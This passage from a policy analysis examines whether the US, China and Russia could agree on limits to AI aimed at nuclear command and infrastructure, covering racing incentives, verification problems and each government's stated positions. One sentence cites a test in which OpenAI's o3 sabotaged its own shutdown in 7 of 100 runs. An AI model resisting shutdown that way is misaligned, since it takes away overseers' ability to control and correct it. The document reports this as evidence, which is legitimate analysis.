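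Suppose the United States leads China in AI by nine months today. Washington expects the lead to grow to 24 months within two years, and Beijing expects it to shrink to three. Both governments wait because they think they will get better terms later, although at least one forecast must be wrong.

The size of the lead matters too. Suppose the leading government thinks it has an 80% chance of winning the race, and values winning at 5 and losing at 0. It expects 4 from racing, so it will turn down an agreement worth 3. It would accept if it thought the race had more than a 25% chance of ending in a disaster that left it with nothing, or if concessions from its rival made the agreement worth more than 4.

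*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building treaty controls into AI chips, reaches a similar result. A country that is very likely to win may refuse to join, but joining can still be rational for a country with an 80% chance of winning, given plausible values for victory and catastrophe. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) likewise suggests that small changes in the gap between the leader and the next country may strongly affect the incentive to sign.

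Analysts disagree about whether a country that is behind in AI would want limits. Dodge and Hochberg think China favours them because they would slow the United States down. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, think China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's progress. Both views could be right, because a country that is behind gains from a rule that slows only the leader but loses from one that keeps it behind.

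China has publicly refused to negotiate a three-way nuclear treaty with the United States and Russia. In February 2026 a US official, Christopher Yeaw, said China might reach parity within four or five years, according to SpaceWar. A freeze on present numbers would leave China with about a sixth as many warheads as the United States, so Beijing has a reason to wait. A freeze on AI for attacking command systems would probably also preserve an American advantage.

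Even a mistaken fear of falling behind can prevent an agreement. Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that Americans misread China's capabilities when they worry that slowing down would let Beijing win. The title refers to the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles.

Fear of losing the AI race also gives the weaker side a reason to keep its tools for attacking infrastructure. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence in which rivals use preventive sabotage to stop any country that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. A Chinese government that took this idea seriously might want access to the power supply of American data centres in case it started to fall behind, and it would lose that safeguard if it agreed to give up the access.

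It is unclear whether a close race makes agreement easier. A Lawfare commentary argues that the closer the race, the more sense a truce makes, because it would preserve the balance of power. But Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that countries are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. A truce between equals may well be worth more to both, but a little cheating could decide who wins. Close rivals would therefore need better ways to check on each other than a country with a long lead would need.

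### Would Beijing cheat, or gain from restraint?

Dodge and Hochberg argue that China would sign an agreement and then break it. They expect that American courts would enforce the limits on American companies, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored them. As evidence, they cite China's record on trade agreements, Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms control treaties. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny China chips, software and expertise.

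In the first game, they assume that an agreement would give the United States 0 and China 5. On that assumption, mutual restraint, worth 3 to each, isn't really available, and even mutual attack, worth 1, is better for Washington than an agreement. They also expect the United States to stay ahead in an unrestricted race, which would make racing worth more than 1.

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue the opposite, that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, is the rational choice for each country. In a single round, this holds only if mutual restraint is worth more than exploiting a restrained rival, as in the second game. It can also hold in repeated play, where each side can punish the other later.

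Roussel and colleagues show how the payoffs could change. In their model, two countries choose whether to race towards superintelligence, which they define as AI that greatly outperforms people in almost every economically important field. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. Winning the race without a catastrophe has a payoff of 1.

A simplified version of the model shows the main result. Winning is worth 1, and a country that races alone has an 85% chance of winning and a 15% chance of a catastrophe in which it loses *C*. Racing is therefore worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*. If both countries pause, each has a 50% chance of winning safely later and the loser gets nothing, so the pause is worth 0.5 to each. Pausing is better once *C* is above about 2.3. If the loser would still get 0.3 from the winner's discoveries, the pause is worth 0.65 and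 the threshold falls to about 1.3.

In the full model, as the harm from a catastrophe increases, each country first becomes willing to pause if it expects the other to, and then willing to pause regardless. There can also be an intermediate case in which the leader pauses and the country behind races to overtake it. Two of the paper's seven contributors are from the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The 15% risk is an informed guess, but the calculation shows what a government would have to believe to choose a pause.

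Dodge and Hochberg leave this shared danger out of their payoffs, although they describe some evidence for it. They cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite being instructed to allow it. They also cite estimates that the West's hold on key AI inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. If those estimates are right, refusing an agreement could give the United States a useful lead now but leave it facing a much stronger rival in the 2030s, with no limits on either side.

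For AI aimed at command systems and infrastructure, however, their advice to refuse limits doesn't depend on their argument that Beijing would cheat, because in the first game each country refuses even if it is certain that the other will keep its word.

The case for pausing frontier AI applies only partly to attack tools. An uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten the country that built it as well as its rivals, whereas a hidden foothold in a power grid mostly threatens the country that owns the grid. Attacks on nuclear command fall in between, because a frightened victim might launch its missiles at the attacker. Washington and Beijing could therefore agree to slow frontier AI development and still refuse to give up the attack tools they already have.

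### Did past agreements come only between equals?

Mahmood argues that arms control has worked only between equals, citing New START and other treaties that set identical limits for Washington and Moscow. The one exception he allows is a country that accepts a disadvantage because it has concluded that it can't win the competition.

Countries have accepted unequal arms limits before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, though in 1934 it gave notice that it would leave. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is even less equal. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them, while the existing nuclear powers kept theirs and promised only to pursue disarmament. The treaty now has 190 parties, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *US Russia Nuclear Arms Control*.

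Agreements between Washington and Moscow weren't always equal either. In 1972 the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks let the Soviet Union keep about 1,600 land-based intercontinental missile launchers and the United States about 1,050. The United States accepted this partly because it was ahead in putting several warheads on one missile. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 set a limit of zero for both countries, but the Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

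Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told the Senate that negotiations could limit a Russian increase and control a Chinese rush to parity. She called this "doable" and said it would benefit all three countries (Gottemoeller, 2025), but China has so far refused to take part.

Equality therefore helps but isn't essential. A weaker country may sign if it gets something in return, or if it expects to lose more by competing. The Treaty of Versailles shows the risk of an agreement with neither incentive. The victors imposed the limits on Germany, which broke them as it recovered and faced no serious consequences.

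AI for attacking command systems and infrastructure is harder to balance in this way than missiles or battleships. In 1972 each side could roughly count the other's launchers and judge whether better warheads made up for having fewer launchers. Washington cannot count China's routes into American utilities, and Beijing does not know how well American AI can track Chinese launchers. Russia would complicate matters further. Mahmood puts it as much as four years behind the United States and China in AI, but its nuclear arsenal is larger than either of theirs. Moscow might demand an American concession on missile defence in return for limits on AI. Washington would then have to make concessions on two forms of damage limitation, AI and missile defence, to secure Russia's promise to limit AI.

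## Why compliance would be hard to check

The United States, China and Russia would more readily accept limits on AI aimed at command systems or infrastructure if each could tell whether the others were complying. Compliance with missile limits has been checked before, but attack software is much harder to check.

### Counting missiles and searching for software

New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. They checked each other in several steps:

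1. Twice a year, each country gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with their locations. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number.
2. Between lists, each country reported changes, such as a missile leaving a base for repair.
3. Each used satellites to watch the other's bases, and both promised not to interfere with them.
4. Up to 18 times a year, inspectors chose a site at short notice. At a missile base they picked one missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts had covered to hide the design.
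5. The inspectors compared what they saw with the list.

If a country secretly put extra warheads on 10% of its missiles and inspectors opened ten missiles a year at random, the inspectors would have a 65% chance of finding a violation within one year and a 96% chance within three. According to *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026), the treaty's expiry ended the last binding arrangement for this kind of openness.

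If the United States and China each promised not to hold AI built to attack the other's command network, an honest declaration would be an empty list, which would give inspectors nowhere to start. The forbidden tool might consist of an ordinary AI model, some instructions and a map of the network, all of which could fit on a few disks. Deleting one copy would not prove that no others remained. In their paper for NIPP, Dodge and Hochberg call it a category error to apply the methods of counting and capping weapons to AI.

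Inspectors would have to prove that a state lacks a forbidden capability. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can show that it has an AI capability by using it, but has great difficulty showing that it lacks one. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50% chance that China has a forbidden tool, and inspectors find nothing. Washington can lower its estimate to about 5% if the inspectors had a 95% chance of finding the tool if it existed, but only to about 44% if they had a 20% chance.

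Hidden access to a power grid is a little easier to check because the traces are in the victim's own network. The United States can search its utilities without sending anyone to China. But the search may miss an intruder, and one who has left may still have working passwords. If engineers find an intruder, they have to work out who it is and whether the break-in happened before the agreement. They also have to rule out ordinary spying, which the agreement would probably still allow.

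### Inspections that help an attacker

Inspectors with unlimited access could find much more, but few governments would let them in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models the trade-off between openness and security described earlier. In the model, an agreement fails if the inspections needed to deter cheating would reveal so much that the inspecting country would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

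In their model, leaving out the discount on future gains, a country won't cheat in secret if:

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that an attempt to cheat produces the weapon in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the benefit that the country loses if the agreement collapses, *G* is what it would gain from the weapon, and *k* is the cost of trying.

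Suppose *λ* is 0.2, *S* is 10, *k* is 1 and the weapon's worth, *G*, is 30. Monitoring then has to catch at least 38% of attempts. If the weapon is worth 40, monitoring has to catch at least 63%. If any inspection able to catch more than half of attempts would reveal too much, an agreement is possible when the weapon is worth 30 but not when it is worth 40.

Iraq in the 1990s shows how badly inspections can go wrong when they also threaten a government's survival. UN inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden his weapons programmes. That office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons, but Iraq had none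 by the time the United States invaded in 2003.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows that careful design can sometimes allow inspections without exposing sensitive information. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories, and the two sides settled for narrower access. At one Soviet factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

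Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a neutron detector that distinguished the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, although the two looked the same from outside. They find no comparable test for AI. Researchers can examine a model's internals, but their methods don't yet give conclusive evidence of what harm it might do.

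Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral monitor could report only whether a country was complying. But the inspected country would have to trust that its rival hadn't infiltrated the monitor, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq.

### What an inspector would learn about nuclear command

Nuclear command is close to the worst case for the trade-off between inspection and security. If China and the United States agreed to keep AI out of the path between warning sensors and national leaders, a Chinese inspector in Colorado or Nebraska would need to see which software processed a warning, how the data travelled and what took over if a link failed. An attacker would want the same information, including whether the backup channels shared software.

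Checking the attacker's side would be no easier. Chinese inspectors looking for forbidden tools at US Cyber Command could learn which weaknesses it had found in Chinese networks. China could then fix those weaknesses, including any the United States used only for spying.

Accusing a rival of cheating could mean revealing secrets. If American engineers found Chinese software in a command network, they might have to publish technical records to convince anyone else. The records could show China how the network was built and how the engineers had found the software. If the evidence came from a spy in Beijing, publishing it might expose the spy.

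A rule about AI in a country's own nuclear command depends less on compliance checks than a rule about AI aimed at a rival's, because leaders have their own reasons to follow the first rule.

### When military and civilian uses look alike

Some technologies are much easier to inspect than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 technologies that modern states have used as weapons, looking at how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and businesses use each one. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

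| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects, such as long-range missiles since 1970 | Modest prospects, such as warships and artillery |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Modest prospects, such as nuclear material | "Dead zone", such as cyber weapons, drones and satellites since 1970 |

Civilian and military uses of nuclear material are hard to tell apart because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Governments nevertheless let international inspectors in, since a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces.

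Arms control is hard to agree on when a technology's civilian and military uses are difficult to tell apart and inspections would reveal sensitive information. American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons faced both problems and failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American space shuttle to count as a weapon. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the information revealed by inspections could create "an unacceptable risk".

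AI for attacking networks has the same two problems, since businesses, defenders and attackers can all use the same model. Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to fail for this reason. This is a forecast, since the 24 technologies they studied included cyber weapons but not AI. The dead zone evidence covers only five cases, and in some of them governments may have had other reasons to refuse agreements.

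The two studies also disagree about why American and Soviet negotiators failed to freeze missile numbers in 1964 but managed to limit them in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe give more credit to the move to underground silos, after which missiles no longer looked like rockets for space exploration. If Coe and Vaynman are right, better monitoring might eventually make limits on AI possible. On Vaynman and Volpe's account, attack tools would also have to become easier to recognise, but they are becoming harder to recognise as general models replace specialised hacking software.

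Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with such technologies instead of what they possess. But a victim can then respond only after the damage is done. A country that loses power for a few hours can still respond, but one that loses its nuclear command may not be able to.

### Three inspections or seven

Even with better technology, governments would still have to agree on how much checking is enough. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Their instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground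 tests (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*).

Daley points out that neither number of inspections, three or seven, came from a technical expert. Suppose instruments recorded 50 suspicious events in a year, five of which were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance. A seismologist could improve these estimates, but couldn't say which chance was high enough to justify the risk of a treaty.

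Daley draws three warnings for AI:

- **Evidence of compliance comes with secrets.** Records that show how a country uses its AI chips may also show how quickly it could mobilise them and which data centres do military work.
- **Better monitoring is also better spying.** AI that detects a forbidden training run can infer other secrets from the same data, including data that a rival collected years earlier.
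- **Politicians decide what counts as adequate.** Opponents of a test ban stressed that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was possible but difficult, and they could treat any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the treaty.

Daley mainly argues that these problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying provides less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying.

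He proposes designing monitoring to reveal whether a country is complying and as little else as possible, and letting that country check what the monitors collected. He also wants joint tests of monitoring methods before governments settle their negotiating positions. He expects these steps to slow the cycle but not stop it, and admits that nobody has shown that filtering information this way would work against a hostile state.

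In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) agree that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and they warn against planning around the worst case. That is good advice for an agreement on AI training, where a violation might take months to matter, but it is harder to follow for nuclear command, where a single successful violation could prevent retaliation.

Daley applies his argument to a fairly modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large AI training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. These runs use thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which makes them easier to detect than secret attack tools. If that agreement would be hard to check, one on attack tools would be much harder.

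### What inspectors could check

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on computing hardware, because it is physical and countable. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these proposals, which involve tracking chips from the factory, putting them in monitored data centres and searching for any that remain hidden. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have inspected, where each could run checks on the other's AI without revealing its details.

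| What to check | Possible methods | What could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Advance declarations, chip records, rerunning part of the declared work | Later uses of the finished model |
| Data centres | Satellites, electricity use, inspectors, sealed cameras | Small or disguised sites |
| Chips | Tracking from the factory, a register of locations | Chips sold before tracking began |
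| Declared testing procedures | Repeating a safety test in a jointly inspected data centre | A different model that the military actually uses |

Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips is feasible because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. As AI comes to need less computing power, they expect the search for hidden chips to be the first check to fail. The research group Epoch AI has located the data centres that hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, and has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million have not been traced to an owning company, though about 1.1 million of them are attributed to China. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a determined search could find more.

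Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 advanced chips. The 1.1 million Chinese chips could fill about 110 sites of that size. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that research on detection may also help violators evade it.

Even a complete register of chips would not show whether a country was aiming AI at command systems or infrastructure. A country could declare a training run, let inspectors watch all of it and pass every agreed test. Its military could then give the finished model a map of a rival's power grid. That would change nothing about the chips or the training, so inspectors would have to see the model's instructions and target, which are among the secrets a military would be least willing to share.

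Using an AI model in an attack takes far less computing power than training it, so a limit on large training runs wouldn't cover attacks. Restrictions on training could still slow the development of better attack tools, but they wouldn't remove the models that governments already have.

Harack and colleagues concentrate on how states make AI because they think agreements about its production are easier to verify than agreements about its use. States can't verify rules for AI in data centres today, but the researchers estimate that they could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, where their main concern is mobile weapons such as drones, they expect verification to improve only from "very limited" to "limited". A hacking agent can run in a data centre, where monitoring might be easier, but its target would still be secret.

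### The Biological Weapons Convention as a test

Verification doesn't have to be perfect, and some useful agreements, such as the Outer Space Treaty, have had no inspections. In a 2026 book on arms control, Vaynman finds that rivals with an informal understanding sometimes turn it into a lightly monitored agreement when domestic politics make the future uncertain.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a harder test because the technology it covers falls in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". The same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspections could expose valuable trade secrets. Talks on adding a verification system failed partly for this reason.

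States accepted the treaty anyway because they thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten their security seriously, according to Harack and colleagues. The United States and Britain considered biological weapons less useful than chemical ones, and President Richard Nixon reportedly said, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Because he had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, the treaty required little more of the United States.

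One sign of the secret Soviet programme came in 1979, when an anthrax leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the United States suspected a violation but couldn't prove it. In 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible. The treaty still gave other countries a clear rule and a reason to condemn biological weapons, but it didn't stop the Soviet Union from building them.

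Nixon reasoned that the United States could tolerate some uncertainty about Soviet biological weapons because it could retaliate with nuclear weapons. That reasoning doesn't apply to a ban on attacking nuclear command, because a country that secretly broke the ban might take away its rival's ability to retaliate. The ban would also require countries to give up an option that their planners still value. Governments had more confidence in chemical weapons inspections but still took decades to agree on the Chemical Weapons Convention.

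An agreement on infrastructure comes closer to passing the test. A country that lost power in several cities because a rival had cheated could still retaliate with conventional or nuclear weapons, so it could accept more uncertainty about hidden access to its networks. But such access is more useful than biological weapons were, particularly to China in a war over Taiwan, and the Soviet Union cheated on the biological weapons ban even though Washington thought it could do without those weapons. Governments might sign an unverifiable ban on hidden access, but they would have little reason to stop searching their own networks or to give up their access to others' networks.

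## What Washington, Beijing and Moscow each want and refuse

The three governments would disagree about what to limit even if they had a perfect method of inspection. The United States wants China to stop expanding its nuclear arsenal, but opposes international control of AI. China wants the two larger nuclear powers to cut their arsenals and Washington to stop restricting Chinese access to AI technology. Russia wants a nuclear deal to cover American missile defence and the British and French arsenals, and it resists new limits on military AI. None of the three has publicly offered to limit AI aimed at a rival's nuclear command system or infrastructure.

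### The end of New START and the stalled talks

New START was failing long before it expired. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, although his government said it would keep to the limits on warheads and launchers. In September 2025 he offered to observe those limits for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but Washington never formally accepted.

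When New START expired on 5 February 2026, the two largest nuclear arsenals had no binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. Trump has said he wants "a new, improved and modernized" deal that includes China, according to the Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*.

There was little diplomacy to build on. American and Russian officials met three times under Joe Biden for a "strategic stability dialogue" before Washington broke it off after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). By early 2024 Biden's government wanted to discuss nuclear weapons, but the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, refused to do so while the United States was arming Ukraine.

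The United States and China last held talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, according to the Arms Control Association. Beijing declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. In 2026, officials from the two countries met quietly on the sidelines of larger gatherings to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing.

Both sets of talks broke down over Ukraine and Taiwan, not over warheads, and talks about AI would be just as vulnerable to those disputes. A crisis over Taiwan would give Washington and Beijing the strongest reason to worry about hidden access to each other's ports and power grids, but it is also when Beijing would be most likely to refuse to meet.

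### The United States: no global rules for AI

Trump said at a meeting of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He called it "super intelligence", or SI, his administration's official term since September. He opposed "any form of robust regulation" or anything that would "control and stifle SI", according to the White House press pool reports in Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

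EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) described Trump's target more narrowly, as global regulation. In both accounts he was talking about AI in general, and his reported remarks don't rule out an agreement with China or Russia on a single military use.

American diplomats have taken a similar line on military AI. In November 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution that encouraged countries to address its risks and meet to discuss them. The delegation objected that the resolution could lead to a "global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024, under Biden. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for American dominance in AI and for action against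 Chinese influence in the international bodies that set rules for it.

The Pentagon also wants AI in systems that a broad rule might cover. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that all three militaries are racing to add AI to nuclear command to process more information faster, which the Pentagon calls a "decision advantage". Kimball runs the Arms Control Association, a Washington-based group that campaigns for nuclear limits, and his claim goes beyond the public evidence of what the three have installed.

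The Pentagon also plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. This further entanglement would make a bargain harder, because a ban on attacking nuclear command would then also shield much of the network that American forces use in conventional war. China and Russia would therefore give up more by accepting it.

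Washington's main request on nuclear weapons is that China stop building them and join an agreement. Kimball complained in September that the Trump administration had promised a "new era" of multilateral arms control after New START but had failed to engage constructively with either China or Russia.

Washington has shown no willingness to limit missile defence. In January 2025 Trump ordered work on a shield for the whole country, which he later called Golden Dome. That May, China and Russia jointly condemned the project as destabilising. Combined with AI that could find missile launchers or disrupt launch orders, such a shield would help the United States limit the damage from a nuclear attack. Washington has not offered to negotiate over either the shield or this kind of AI.

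### China: deep cuts first and no technology barriers

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. It says it keeps its arsenal at the minimum its security requires, but it has never published a number. It has traditionally refused to negotiate limits until the United States and Russia have made deep cuts. Beijing can therefore keep building in the meantime without revealing how many warheads it has or plans to have.

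Beijing treats AI as a subject for arms control. The foreign ministry's Department of Arms Control deals with military AI as well as nuclear weapons, and the government's arms control white paper of November 2025 discusses AI alongside cyberspace and outer space. In a 2021 position paper for UN talks, China asked countries, especially the major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, but it didn't define "absolute". China's military was trying to catch up with the United States, and its procurement requests show that it wanted AI for cyber operations and targeting. In practice, a rule against seeking absolute advantage would restrict the United States, as the leader, long before it restricted China.

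China also objects to technology barriers. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it opposed using technological monopolies and coercive measures to obstruct other countries' AI development, a complaint mainly about American export controls. Those controls have since tightened. A few days before Trump spoke at APEC, the United States moved to limit several countries' ability to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

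The dispute over chips affects what verification China could accept. The most practical proposals for checking an AI agreement start with a register of advanced chips and their locations. Beijing could see such a register as export controls in another form, because it would show Washington which chips China had obtained despite the existing controls and where to look for the suppliers.

Xi Jinping sounded more interested in cooperation than Trump did. In Shenzhen he urged the two countries to work together on AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, EconoTimes reported. He and Trump had already agreed at earlier 2026 meetings to improve communication about AI risks (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Neither step would require the Chinese military to give up access to American networks.

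China has denied responsibility for Volt Typhoon, so it can't easily offer to withdraw the group from American utilities. Moscow and Trump have made similar denials about their own countries' operations. A government that wanted to trade away hidden access would have to admit having it, or find wording that let it give up the access without admitting anything.

### Russia: missile defence, allied arsenals and Perimeter

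Moscow wants any successor to New START to take account of more than Russian and American long-range weapons. It has long complained about American missile defence, and it says that if China joins the talks, Britain and France should too. It also links nuclear talks to its wider relations with Washington, as Lavrov did in 2024. One of the American negotiators' main aims is to limit Russia's large stock of shorter-range nuclear weapons, which New START never covered and which Moscow has been especially unwilling to discuss.

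Russia argues that existing international law is enough to govern military AI and that the case for new restrictions is unconvincing. In November 2026, countries at UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator, agreed to develop regulations by 2028, but Russian opposition weakened the outcome, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) adds that the United States was also among the opponents and that the agreement left open whether future rules would be legally binding.

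Russia does support international discussion of civilian AI. Four days after those talks ended, a UN committee approved a Russian resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, over American and European objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reported that the Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov said the resolution had the support of countries that wanted a digital future without dictates from a few states and corporations. Because the draft left out military uses, Moscow could campaign against an American monopoly on AI without accepting any limit on its own armed forces.

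Russia also has an unusual reason to avoid detailed rules on automation in nuclear command. In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service a system called Perimeter, built to ensure retaliation even if an American strike killed the leadership. Former Soviet officers described it to the journalist David Hoffman for his book *The Dead Hand* (2009). It was meant to work roughly like this:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on.
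2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, radiation and shock waves.
3. The system checks whether it still has contact with the national leadership and the General Staff.
4. If there have been explosions and contact is lost, a small crew in a deep bunker gains the authority to launch.
5. The crew fires command rockets, which fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

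Perimeter is semi-automatic because machines determine whether an attack has happened, while a human crew carries out the launch. Hoffman reports that Soviet designers considered a version without a crew but didn't build it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. Little is publicly known about how it works today or whether Russia has added modern AI to it.

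A rule that people must decide on nuclear use might not affect Russia's Perimeter system, because it still has a human crew. But that crew would be cut off from its leaders and would depend on sensor data. A rule that also covered attack detection would require Moscow to explain one of its most secret systems.

Perimeter also makes attacks on Russian command more dangerous. Loss of contact with the General Staff is one of the conditions for giving the bunker crew authority to launch, and a cyberattack could cause it. Nuclear explosions are another, so a cyberattack alone shouldn't lead to a launch. But in a war that had already gone nuclear on a small scale, cutting the General Staff's communications might leave the decision to a few isolated officers instead of preventing retaliation.

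### Votes at the UN and the REAIM summits

As of March 2025, no international framework specifically covered AI in nuclear systems, according to SIPRI (2025). Mexico proposed a first step that autumn. The nonbinding resolution that followed, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear powers to publish policies stating that such systems will not on their own initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons.

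The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear power voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

Their stated reasons differed (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*). Russia said the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves before the whole assembly did. The United States, Britain and France said the text ignored the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command, and China gave a similar reason.

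The resolution's wording explains much of the apparent conflict between these votes and the idea that a rule about a country's own nuclear command requires little of it. Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the resolution called for human control over the whole command system, including the warning sensors and communications where armed forces want AI for its speed. It also called for published policies from governments that reveal as little as they can. *AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024) warned that fear of falling behind rivals might lead the five main nuclear powers to add AI to these systems before anyone had verified its reliability.

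The preamble noted the affirmation by Washington and Beijing and a similar one by London and Paris. Of the five NPT nuclear-weapon states, only Russia had no such statement for the assembly to cite.

Even this resolution's demands applied only to a state's own systems, and none addressed the use of AI against another state's nuclear command. Pakistan came closest to raising the subject when it complained that the text left out AI-related nuclear risks beyond command systems.

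A second resolution, on military AI in general, won much wider support. The assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 166 votes to 5 in November 2025, with the United States and Russia again among the opponents. According to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026), the resolution led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026, the first on military AI under UN auspices. The organisers called it an "informal exchange".

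Governments have also discussed military AI outside the UN, at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. The United States and China both endorsed a broad statement at the first summit, in 2023, but the organisers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

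| Occasion | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM statement, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Not invited |
| REAIM statement, 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| UN committee vote on military AI, November 2025 | Against | Not among the opponents | Against |
| UN vote on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| REAIM declaration, 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign |

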